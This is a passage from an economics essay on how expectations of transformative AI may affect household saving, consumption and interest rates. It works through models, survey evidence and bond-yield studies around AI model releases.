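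This is weak evidence about anticipation, because productivity also rose within three months, so the boom may have come from AI already in use. It is also weak evidence about the AI of 2026, because the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Natoli reports in *The macroeconomic effects of AI innovation* that increases in the AI content of US patents between 1980 and 2019 were followed by a similar expansion and a rise in inequality.

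Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show how automation could cause a slump even though it raises productivity. In their model, workers spend all their wages and the owners of capital save part of their income. Write Y for output, J for the share of income that goes to owners, and S for what owners spend on consumption and investment together. Workers spend (1 − J)Y, so

Y = (1 − J)Y + S, which gives Y = S / J

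In the earlier example, AI raised what the economy could produce from 100 to 130, cut the labor share from 60% to 40%, and raised J from 0.4 to 0.6. Before AI, owners spent 40, so output was 100. With AI, the economy sells 130 only if owners raise their spending to 78. If they raise it only to 60, output stays at 100 and wages fall from 60 to 40.

Economists disagree about how likely this is. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, was not convinced by a widely read February 2026 essay that predicted a collapse in spending as AI replaced office workers. He argued that income always goes to someone and that someone must be buying what the economy produces. But that is also true in the example when output is stuck at 100, and the economy still produces 30 less than it could.

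The central bank can prevent a slump if it cuts interest rates enough for owners to invest more. Fornaro and Wolf find that automation then causes a boom, led at first by investment, and that workers' consumption eventually rises too. Early in the boom, firms need fewer workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay, so real wages fall through higher inflation. Households spending ahead of gains do not cause this inflation. Fornaro and Wolf don't claim that a slump is the likely outcome.

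Workers in this model spend whatever they earn each year, so a forecast of lower wages can't change what they do. In the textbook model, workers who expect lower wages consume less and work more today. The spending they give up goes into investment, so bad news for workers causes a boom before automation arrives. The translator from the earlier example fits neither model, because she can save in advance but may not find clients for the extra hours. If many people are in her position and interest rates don't fall, their saving would reduce sales and could cause a slump before AI has replaced anyone.

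In one version of Jaimovich and Rebelo's model, changing the number of workers is costly, so firms that expect to need more people later start hiring early. This makes it easier for the model to produce a boom, even when wealth effects are strong. Firms that expect AI to do the work would have the opposite incentive and could slow hiring now. Investment is the response most likely to carry over to AI, because firms that expect high profits from it have a reason to build data centers whether wages rise or fall.

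News about AI changes how uncertain people are as well as how much growth they expect. *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026) measures this uncertainty from newspaper coverage and finds that higher uncertainty lowers share prices, hours and wages. The patent studies don't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of expected growth. Their shocks also have no single date on which everyone heard the news, unlike the AI model releases around which economists study bond yields.

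Finally, past news was small compared with what rapid AI progress might bring. The typical shock in Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić's study eventually raised productivity by about 0.3%. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected rapid AI progress to add about 0.8 percentage points to yearly growth relative to their overall forecast, or about 4% to output after five years. Vector autoregressions of this kind assume that news ten times as large has ten times the effect, and shocks of 0.3% are too small to test that assumption.

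## Whether households save more or less when they expect automation

Households consumed more after past news of better technology because they expected to be richer. Households that expect AI to raise their incomes have the same reason to save less. But households may save more if they fear losing jobs or want to own capital before AI takes over paid work.

### How much a worried worker would save

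In a simple example, a worker lives for two periods, today and tomorrow, and earns 100 today. Her well-being in each period is the logarithm of what she consumes, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she consumes twice as much. She cares equally about both periods, and savings earn no interest. If she is sure of earning 100 tomorrow as well, she saves nothing.

Then she comes to believe that there is a 20% chance that AI will cut tomorrow's income to 40. (A 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years was also the average answer of the US workers whom Hartley and colleagues surveyed.) She chooses her saving, s, to maximize

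ln(100 − s) + 0.8 ln(100 + s) + 0.2 ln(40 + s)

At the best choice, a dollar is worth as much to her today as it will be, on average, tomorrow:

1/(100 − s) = 0.8/(100 + s) + 0.2/(40 + s)

This simplifies to s² + 46s − 600 = 0, so she saves about 10.6.

Her average income tomorrow is 88. If she were certain of earning exactly 88, she would save 6 and consume 94 in both periods, so 6 of the 10.6 she saves makes up for the lower average. The other 4.6 is precautionary saving against the bad case. If she saved only 6, she would have 46 to spend in that case, and a dollar would be worth about twice as much to her as it is today.

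The split changes with how likely she thinks the loss is.

| Chance that income falls to 40 | Saving today | Part that offsets lower average income | Precautionary part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 10.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 |

Precaution accounts for more than half of the extra saving when an income loss is unlikely, and for none of it when the loss is certain. Workers who are sure that AI will cut their income save the most, but only because they expect to be poorer.

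Good news has the opposite effect. If she were certain that AI would raise tomorrow's income to 120, she would want to consume 110 in both periods, so she would borrow 10 today or withdraw it from savings.

Wanting to own capital makes her save more. Suppose she can buy shares that double in value if AI cuts her income and otherwise keep their value. She then saves 17.6 instead of 10.6, because each dollar she saves becomes two when she needs money most. But other people want such shares for the same reason, and the more they bid up the price, the fewer shares each of her dollars buys.

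### When the worry has no effect on saving

The worker can save 10.6 only if she has it to spare. Suppose she is short of work and earns 75 this year, but expects to earn 100 next year. If she had no fear of AI, she would want to borrow 12.5 to even out her spending. With a 20% chance that AI will cut next year's income to 40, she would still want to borrow 0.9. If no bank will lend to her, she saves nothing in either case, so her fear doesn't change her saving.

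Inflation can also cancel most of the response, but only if people expect their pay to recover. If higher prices cut what today's pay buys from 100 to 80, and she expects her pay to catch up by tomorrow, she saves only 1.4. If higher prices permanently cut the buying power of everything she might earn by a fifth, she still saves 10.6% of her income.

Neither a borrowing limit nor inflation can make a worker who is worried about automation save less than an unworried worker with the same finances. The risk always gives her an extra reason to save, even if she can't act on it. If worried workers do plan to save less than others, something else must explain it.

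Access to credit also matters for people who have money to spare. *Perceived Precautionary Savings Motives* studies customers of a digital bank who received a line of credit. Those who had been saving a lot permanently raised their spending by saving less, without going into debt. They did not differ systematically from other customers in the factors economists usually expect to drive precautionary saving, but they believed more strongly that they needed savings. The credit line apparently replaced part of their savings cushion. Fear of AI should therefore raise saving most among people who have some spare income but no easy way to borrow.

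Automation that has already happened can lower saving, because people who have lost pay have less to save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats workers' savings as one source of money for further automation, and cites a 2012 study in which Sachs and Kotlikoff show that displacement can reduce later investment by reducing what workers can save. Precautionary saving may not make up for this. In the model of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, workers save against bad luck, but the economy still ends up with less capital than it would have had without automation if many workers are exposed to it, retraining goes badly and few people own the gains. Both models describe an economy that is already automating, so a fall in saving after people lose income is compatible with a rise beforehand.

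### A race to own capital

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, works out what happens if everybody tries to own more capital before AI arrives. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households don't know when transformative AI will come, but they do know what it will do. Productivity growth will jump from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI will replace all human labor at once. The total amount of labor stays the same, but its wages now go to the households that control the AI. Household i's share depends on its capital, kᵢ, at the moment of invention:

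lᵢ = (kᵢ/K)^λ ÷ the average of (kⱼ/K)^λ over all households j

Here lᵢ is the AI labor that the household controls, K is average capital, and λ measures how strongly the division of AI labor depends on wealth. If one household has $100,000 and another has $200,000, each gets half of the AI labor when λ is 0. The richer one gets two-thirds when λ is 1, 80% when λ is 2, and 94% when λ is 4.

When λ is above 0, a household can raise its future income by saving more than others do. With λ at 1, a household that is 10% richer than the rest gets 10% more AI labor. But all households in the model start with the same wealth and beliefs, so they all save the same amount. Their shares of AI labor stay the same, and they have given up consumption without getting ahead of one another. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and all end up worse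 off.

The race also separates the interest rate from the return on capital. In standard models the two are equal, because a saver can choose freely between lending money and buying machines. In this model, capital also brings a claim on AI labor, and bonds don't. If the two paid the same, everybody would want to borrow in order to buy capital, and nobody would want to lend. The interest rate therefore has to rise until the urge to borrow disappears. Roughly,

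interest rate = return on capital + pλV/k

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year, V is today's value of all the wages that a household's AI labor would earn afterwards, and k is the household's capital. If p is 3%, λ is 1 and V is three times k, lenders need 9 percentage points more than capital earns by producing goods. Meanwhile the extra saving adds to the stock of machines, so the return on each one falls. Households accept the low return because of the claim that comes with it.

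Maresca takes the probability that AI arrives in each year from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, and by Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose users assign more probability to the next few years than Cotra does. The table gives the interest rates in the first year after households adopt these beliefs.

| Wealth sensitivity (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
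|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

One-year interest rates are 10% to 16% when AI labor goes to households in proportion to their wealth (λ = 1), compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect who gets it. Raising λ above 1 increases rates only slightly, probably because households at λ = 1 already save so much that they have little consumption left to cut.

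Setting λ to 0 is equivalent to giving each household an AI worker that exactly replaces its own labor. People then expect only to be richer, and they consume so much in advance that saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. When λ is 1, saving starts at around 80% of output. Both cases use the same forecast of AI and differ only in who will control the AI.

Real households have rent to pay and will not save 80% of their income, a figure Maresca calls extreme. Maresca also acknowledges that most households hold beliefs far from those of Cotra or Metaculus users. If only a few people believed the forecasts, they could still race one another to save, but they would have less effect on interest rates. The model does not include differences in belief or wealth. In reality, a cleaner with $500 in the bank has little to gain from racing people with millions, and even less if λ is high.

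The prisoner's dilemma also depends on the assumption that saving affects neither when AI arrives nor how much of it there is. In reality, savings pay for data centers. More saving could bring AI sooner and supply more AI labor, so the consumption that households gave up would not be wasted. Maresca acknowledges that the pace of AI development probably depends on investment, but leaves it to later work to model AI labor as something people can build more of, like machines. Even if the race were not wasteful, each household would still have a reason to save more if its wealth determined its share of the larger supply of AI labor.

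It is harder to tell whether λ is above 0 at all. Maresca argues that it may be well above 1, because control of AI could concentrate among the very rich, but assumes values for λ instead of estimating them. Households don't know λ either. Someone who expects the government to share out the gains from AI has less reason to save for a larger share of them.

### Spending and saving nationwide

US households saved 4.1% of their disposable income in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Their spending after inflation was almost the same as in September, and prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, defines personal saving as income minus taxes and outlays in *Personal Saving Rate* (2026), so money that people put into shares or a house counts as saving.

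The effect of AI fears on the national saving rate would be hard to detect even if every worried worker behaved as in the example. About a tenth of workers in the Boston Fed's survey feared for their job. If a tenth of households, earning a tenth of all income, saved an extra 10.6% of their income, the national rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

Gains on AI shares may have lowered the saving rate by about as much. The economist Yaros estimated that one year of gains on technology shares would raise annual consumption by nearly $250 billion (Fortune, 2025), about 1% of the roughly $24 trillion in disposable income that the October figures imply. JPMorgan analysts quoted in the same article estimated that households had gained more than $5 trillion in a year from 30 AI-linked stocks.

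Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, used data from 1990 to 2019 to estimate how consumption responds to income, government transfers, credit, unemployment and household wealth. They used these estimates to attribute about half of 2025's 2.1% consumption growth to rising wealth. The S&P 500 had gained around 80% in three years. They note that greater wealth makes it easier to borrow and reduces the need to save as a precaution. A well-paid programmer with a large share portfolio might therefore fear for her job more than she did in 2022 and still save less.

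This spending depends on what investors expect from AI, not necessarily on what the households themselves expect. Someone whose pension fund has grown by half can afford to spend more whether or not she believes AI will change the economy. If AI disappointed investors and share prices fell, spending would fall even among people who had no opinion about AI.

A record 33% of US household wealth was in stocks at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that people are trying to own capital before AI devalues their labor, because the percentage rises with stock prices even if nobody buys anything. A family with $25,000 in stocks and $75,000 in other assets has 25% of its wealth in stocks. If the stocks gain 80%, it has 37.5% in stocks without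 making a trade.

Household spending data test precaution more closely, though not in response to AI. *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending* tests whether people spend less when unemployment becomes more likely in their occupation. In two large US surveys, they did not spend significantly less on groceries, restaurants, recreation or discretionary purchases, even during the Great Recession. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect, and the two-period example predicts a drop of only about 3% of income for a 5% risk. But people may judge their risk by national unemployment or their own situation and pay little attention to their occupation. If so, a forecast that AI will replace translators might barely change translators' spending until they lose clients.

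*Does artificial intelligence improve or reduce the level of regional savings?* starts from the idea that people save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI. Using data on Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020, it finds that savings rose with AI up to a point and then fell. This is weak evidence about how expectations affect saving, because city totals don't show what residents feared.

### US workers who expect to save less

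Cecelia Chapleau, Daniel Cooper and Rees Hagler at the Boston Fed compared workers' fears about AI with their saving plans. In December 2024, 11% of the employed people they surveyed expected to save a lower share of their earnings the next year, and a year later 21% did. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than those who didn't, after adjusting for demographics, finances, location and employment. The adjustment also covered whether people's saving rate had already fallen between 2023 and 2024, in case some were going through a bad few years.

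Even after these adjustments, the result is only a correlation. The researchers suggest that worried workers may already have been in financial trouble or have expected it.

Rising prices partly explain why some workers expected to save less. About 41% of workers said they could not have afforded in 2025 what they had bought in 2024, and 35% of this group expected a lower saving rate, compared with 11% of the rest. With other factors held constant, being able to afford less had about twice the effect of worrying about AI. People who could afford less but did not worry about AI were 13 percentage points more likely to expect a lower saving rate than people with neither problem. The difference was nearly twice as large for people with both problems.

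In the two-period example, a drop in real income can cancel the effect of worry on saving but can't reverse it, so it can't fully explain the survey results. Timing is a good candidate for the rest of the explanation. A worker who expects to lose her job next year would save now and live on her savings then. If asked whether she will save a smaller share of her income next year, she should say yes. The precautionary motive predicts higher saving only before the loss, and the survey's statement about worry gives no date for the loss.

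The answers also depend on what counts as saving. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler describe the saving rate as the share of income that people planned to save "rather than invest or spend". Under that definition, a worker who buys shares in AI companies instead of paying into a savings account is saving less, although in the national accounts her saving is unchanged. So if fear of AI makes people want to own capital, the survey could record this as a fall in saving. It is unclear how many respondents applied this definition, because the statement they agreed or disagreed with mentions only saving a lower share of earnings.

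Worried workers were more likely than unworried workers to expect to save less, by about 15 percentage points in 2024 but only about 5 in 2025. The gap narrowed because unworried workers were 10 points more likely to expect this in 2025 than in 2024, while the likelihood among worried workers was about the same in both years. Neither gap is precise, since fewer than 70 of the workers surveyed in 2024 were worried.

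The effect was largest among men and among workers over 45. Worried workers over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely than unworried younger workers to expect a lower saving rate. If the effect came from fear of a distant loss, it should be largest among people with decades of work ahead. But older workers usually have more savings to fall back on, and younger workers who save almost nothing have little room to save less.

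Workers who expected AI to make them more productive were less likely to expect a lower saving rate, even though people who expect to be richer should want to save less. The Boston Fed researchers suggest that these workers expect raises, which would give them more room to save. Someone who now has to spend all her pay could use a raise to start saving.

### Pension saving in Luxembourg

Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, in *Threats of AI?*, find the opposite. They surveyed workers in Luxembourg about the risks that AI and other advanced technologies posed to their future, and measured precautionary saving by contributions to voluntary pension plans. Workers who perceived more risk saved more, and this effect came mainly from people who typically hold less stable jobs.

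To find out whether the fear causes the saving, Lee and colleagues use instrumental variables. The method needs a variable that changes how much risk workers perceive but does not otherwise affect their pension contributions. Contract review dates met the equivalent requirement for firms buying Copilot, but such a variable is hard to find for beliefs. Routine work, for example, can make a job look vulnerable, but routine jobs also tend to pay less, and people with low pay contribute less to pensions. This would make the estimated effect of fear on saving too low, so it could not produce a positive result by itself. An error in the other direction would be more serious. If cautious people both worry more about technology and plan more for retirement, a simple comparison would show a link even if the fear had no effect.

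Workers in Luxembourg also have a reason to save that has nothing to do with AI. In *Securing the pension system for future generations*, an OECD chapter, Schwellnus expects the number of pensioners to more than triple by 2070 and calls the current public system unsustainable. The proposed reform includes higher contributions and later retirement. The pension problem affects workers whether or not they fear AI, so it can't by itself explain why the fearful save more. But it could make a private pension the obvious place for them to put extra money, or the same people could be pessimistic about both their job and their state pension.

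The two surveys may not contradict each other, because they measure saving differently. A worker who fears AI might move $200 a month from a savings account into a private pension. She would be saving more by Lee and colleagues' measure, less by the Boston Fed's definition if she thinks of the pension as an investment, and the same amount in the national accounts. The Luxembourg study also measures what people contribute, while the US survey asks how they expect their saving rate to change over the next year. A worker who raised her contributions sharply this year and plans to contribute a little less next year would count as a saver in the Luxembourg study and as cutting back in the US survey.

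How people save should also depend on the kind of loss they expect. Savers usually can't withdraw pension money until they are old, so a pension is little help to someone who expects to lose her job next spring, but it makes more sense for someone who expects lower wages over the next 20 years. If the pension fund holds shares, it also gives her a claim on the profits of the firms that replace workers. Lee and colleagues call the contributions precautionary, but the wish to own capital before labor loses value would produce the same pattern. Data on how much the same workers put into cash, shares and pensions, and on when they expect AI to affect their pay, could separate the two motives, because workers who expect to lose their jobs soon should build up cash, while those who expect wages to decline slowly should buy assets.

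## What interest rates say about expectations of AI

Households push interest rates down when they save more because they fear automation, and push them up when they spend more now because they expect to be richer later. The interest rate on a 30-year government bond therefore depends partly on what savers and borrowers expect of the next 30 years, and economists have tried to infer from it whether investors expect transformative AI. This is difficult because good news about AI can plausibly move interest rates in either direction.

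### The Euler equation

A household can consume one more unit today, or buy a bond and consume slightly more than one extra unit next year. If the bond were the better choice, the household would buy more bonds and consume less today until the two choices were equally good, which is the condition the Euler equation expresses.

Let C₀ be consumption today, C₁ consumption next year, and r the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), where γ sets how fast that value falls as people get richer. The earlier saving examples had a γ of 1. If γ is 2, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra unit only a quarter as much. Economists call γ risk aversion, because people whose extra dollars lose value quickly also dislike gambles. People count next year for less because they are impatient, at a rate ρ, and because there is a risk m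 that humanity won't survive the year. The two choices are equally good when

C₀^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ − m) × E[C₁^(−γ)]

where E is the average over possible futures. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean μ and volatility σ, this becomes

r = ρ + m + γμ − ½γ²σ²

Impatience and extinction risk raise the interest rate because people want a bigger reward for waiting. Expected growth raises it because people who will be richer next year have less use for an extra dollar then. Uncertainty lowers it because people save more as a precaution, which makes borrowing cheaper.

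The table starts from ρ = 1%, γ = 2, growth of 1.5% and volatility of 2%, and changes one belief at a time.

| Belief | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.9% |
| Consumption will grow 5% a year | 10.9% |
| Extinction has a 1% chance each year | 4.9% |
| Volatility of growth is 10% | 2.0% |

Economists usually choose values of γ between 0.5 and 5, so one extra percentage point of expected growth could raise the interest rate by anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percentage points.

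### Why a boom and a catastrophe both raise rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices reflect what investors know.) People would save less if they expected AI to make everyone rich, because they would want to spend now, or if they expected it to kill everyone, because they would have no reason to save. Real interest rates should be high in both cases, but rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either transformative AI was a long way off, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

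The fuller version is *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which defines a good outcome as growth above 30% a year and a bad one as extinction. With impatience of 1% and γ of 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries had at the time, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

They prefer bonds to shares as a gauge because expectations of AI could raise or lower share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, and even in a boom the profits might go to a company that isn't publicly traded or to a government that seized the technology. Higher interest rates would also make future profits worth less today. Depending on γ, that effect alone could outweigh the higher profits.

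The argument about extinction holds in all the models they consider, but the argument about growth has exceptions. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, a boom that lifts everyone equally doesn't make a future dollar less valuable. New goods are another exception. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that growth "is not really one thing". If AI only makes more of today's food and clothing, a dollar in 2050 will be worth little to people who already have plenty. If AI invents a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to a life, a dollar in 2050 could buy something that no amount of money can buy today, and saving for it makes sense even for people who expect to be rich.

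There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both studies look at how people respond to their own risk of death. Someone who expects to die early may still save for her children, but she would not have that reason to save if everyone were going to die.

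To test the effect of growth, they used forecasts for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. They compared forecasts of growth over the next ten years with ten-year real interest rates. They took these rates from inflation-linked bonds where possible and corrected them for the risk of government default. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point, and almost all were statistically significant.

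This supports the direction of the effect, but growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates, and usually much less. The results are also only correlations, because the part of the study that would use patents to isolate cause and effect was unfinished. The sample excludes cases in which a growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so applying the results to 30% growth is an enormous extrapolation.

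The estimate is more useful for smaller booms. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected rapid AI progress to add about 0.8 percentage points to yearly growth. If investors shared that forecast and were certain of rapid progress, real rates would rise by only about 0.4 points. Low rates are therefore compatible with investors expecting AI to surpass people at most tasks by 2030, provided they also expect it to change the economy slowly.

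### What a 30-year yield can rule out

Take a bond that pays $100 after inflation, once, in 30 years. At a yield of 2% it costs about $55 today. Now suppose investors come to think there is a 20% chance that the $100 will be worthless to them, either because they will be dead or because they will be so rich that it makes no difference. They will pay 20% less, or about $44, and the yield rises to 2.74%. The increase is

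−ln(0.8) / 30 = 0.0074

or 0.74 percentage points a year.

That is a small change for such a dramatic belief. Partial abundance would have nearly the same effect. If γ were 1, a 20% chance that people would be ten times richer than otherwise would raise the yield by 0.66 points. A 50% chance that the bond will be worthless would raise it by 2.3 points.

A 20% chance of transformative AI could easily be hidden in real interest rates, because they move by as much for other reasons. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, report that forecasters' estimates of the long-run real rate in the US fell by just over two points before the pandemic and have since risen by about one. The low yields of 2023 are much better evidence that investors were not nearly certain of transformative AI. In Chow and colleagues' example, the 30-year real rate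 would have been above 10% if investors had been sure that growth would jump from 1% to 30% after 20 years.

If the 20% chance falls entirely within the next ten years, the yield on a ten-year bond rises by 2.2 percentage points, three times as much as the yield on a 30-year bond. Expectations that AI will arrive soon should therefore show up first in ten-year yields.

Prices also might not reflect investors' strong beliefs. Someone who thinks the bond is worth $44 can sell it short at $55, but she profits only if other investors come to agree with her while she can still enjoy the money, which she can't do if humanity dies out. Chow and colleagues' second explanation, that investors underestimate AI, is therefore harder to dismiss than it would be for an ordinary forecast. Todd scored past predictions and found that most forecasters did underestimate AI.

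High yields are also hard to interpret. In May 2026, yields on 30-year US government bonds (Treasuries) reached their highest level since 2007. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes analysts who attribute the rise partly to AI and partly to inflation and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. AI can raise yields through borrowing, because borrowers have to offer higher yields to sell more long-term debt. Technology companies had already raised $250 billion in debt markets that year, and De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect AI data centers to need large and persistent financing.

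The AI borrowing explanation also has limits. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the effect is strongest when AI companies' bonds are close substitutes for Treasuries, and many of these bonds have become weaker substitutes since late 2025. Even if AI borrowing did raise yields, the increase would come from spending that is already happening, and it would raise mortgage rates even for households that have never heard of transformative AI.

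### Yields around AI model releases

One way around this problem is to look at short periods in which investors learned something about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, although Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies that an impressive model should raise them. The average fall was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release.

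Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Information may have leaked, since outside testers often get a model early. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But because the fall started before the release, it could also have some other cause.

With only 30 dates, a few coincidences could produce a pattern. Andrews and Farboodi checked this in two main ways. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much around the random dates. They also kept the real dates but shifted the yield history forward or back by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for the fact that labs may time their releases in response to one another, which random dates would miss. But it needs data from long after each release, so they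 had to drop the releases after early July 2025.

The study then split the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, moved afterward. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing a movement at least that large by chance if releases had no effect. The p-values are corrected for the number of different bonds studied.

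| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier AI forecasts | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with earlier AI forecasts | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later AI forecasts | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with later AI forecasts | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the 15-day window and weak for the 30-day one. A third test, which ranks releases by how far the forecast moved and how far yields moved, has the same result. Yields fell most when forecasts shifted furthest toward an earlier date, with a p-value of 0.003 over 15 days and 0.441 over 30.

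Other news could have caused some of the fall in long-term yields around the AI model releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any single date hardly changed Andrews and Farboodi's results, but dropping some combinations of two or three dates made them statistically insignificant. Long-term yields fell by more around the 17 releases than around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or big technology conferences.

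Yields fell after good news about AI progress but, oddly, didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that this is because the bad news was not very bad. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by half a point on average around the 13 "later" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. A model can disappoint people who expected general AI next year and still make them more confident that it is coming. Most of the difference between the two averages comes from 2022 and 2023, though, because by late 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and had little room to rise.

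### Open-weight models

The labs in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them only on the labs' terms. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including Meta's Llama and models from the Chinese labs Alibaba and DeepSeek.

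Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower, while after an open release they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. Across all 47 releases together, the effect was close to zero.

The fall in yields after closed releases is a more reliable result than the rise after open releases, which Björkegren can't distinguish from the general upward trend in yields in some checks. The difference between the two groups survives most of the checks. Open models tend to be weaker than the best closed models, and many come from China, but Björkegren found that neither fact explained the movements in yields. Changes in the Metaculus forecast did not explain them consistently either, which is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's finding. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell after releases that moved forecasts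 to earlier dates, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

Adding up the effects of many releases also gives an implausible result for closed models. According to Björkegren, Andrews and Farboodi's earlier estimates imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. If so, something else must have raised yields by more than that.

Christensen and Rudebusch instead estimated the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the term premium, which is the extra yield investors want for the risk of holding a long-term bond. They then added up how much four versions of this estimate changed from the day before each of 26 AI releases to the day after. Across all the releases, the estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about one basis point per release. Over the same five years, the estimates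 rose overall by about one percentage point. Neither AI news nor news about government deficits accounts for most of that rise.

Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI should affect this rate. Michael Barr, a governor, expects AI to raise it, because firms will borrow to invest and households will save less if they expect higher pay. Kevin Warsh, the chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, have argued that AI lets the economy produce so much more that the Fed can keep rates lower without causing inflation. The fall around releases fits Warsh's view better, but a point per release is far too little to base policy on.

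### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Under the Euler equation, lower yields mean that investors expect slower consumption growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi could separate uncertainty from the other two. If people are unsure how fast AI will make the economy grow in the long run, the range of possible incomes widens every year, so uncertainty should lower interest rates for year 20 more than for year 11. Interest rates for all years that far ahead fell by about the same amount, which suggests that uncertainty played little part.

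**Slower growth.** With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over all 30 releases, the total is 1.47 points, about as much as consumption normally grows in a year. Investors seem unlikely to have become so gloomy after releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. American college graduates in Aoki and colleagues' experiment did take AI news as a sign of a slump, but bond investors would need to hold that view strongly and almost unanimously.

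**Fewer extreme outcomes.** Alternatively, each release may have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or complete abundance by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all releases. Their estimate would then have had to start at 2.93% a year or higher, which implies at least about a 45% chance of an extreme outcome between 10 and 30 years ahead. That belief alone would have added about 2.9 points to real interest rates for those years, but the ten-year US real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

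Andrews and Farboodi found more direct evidence that a change in the chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it. Extinction or abundance would make an ordinary Treasury and an inflation-protected one equally worthless, so a change in the probability of either should change both prices by the same percentage. But at maturities of nine years and over, ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-protected ones.

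**Gains that go to shareholders.** Caleb Maresca's model of a race to save produced interest rates of 10% to 16%, but in his newer model transformative AI lowers rates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the newer model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return shareholders get over the safe rate, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

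Interest rates can stay low despite high expected growth if AI moves wealth toward people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds gain little or lose pay. Suppose wage earners account for 70% of consumption and shareholders for 30%. If wage earners expect to consume 0.5% less next year and shareholders 38% more, total consumption grows by about 11%. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, the interest rate would be about 23% if everyone shared equally in that growth. But wage earners who expect to consume less are willing to lend at 0%.

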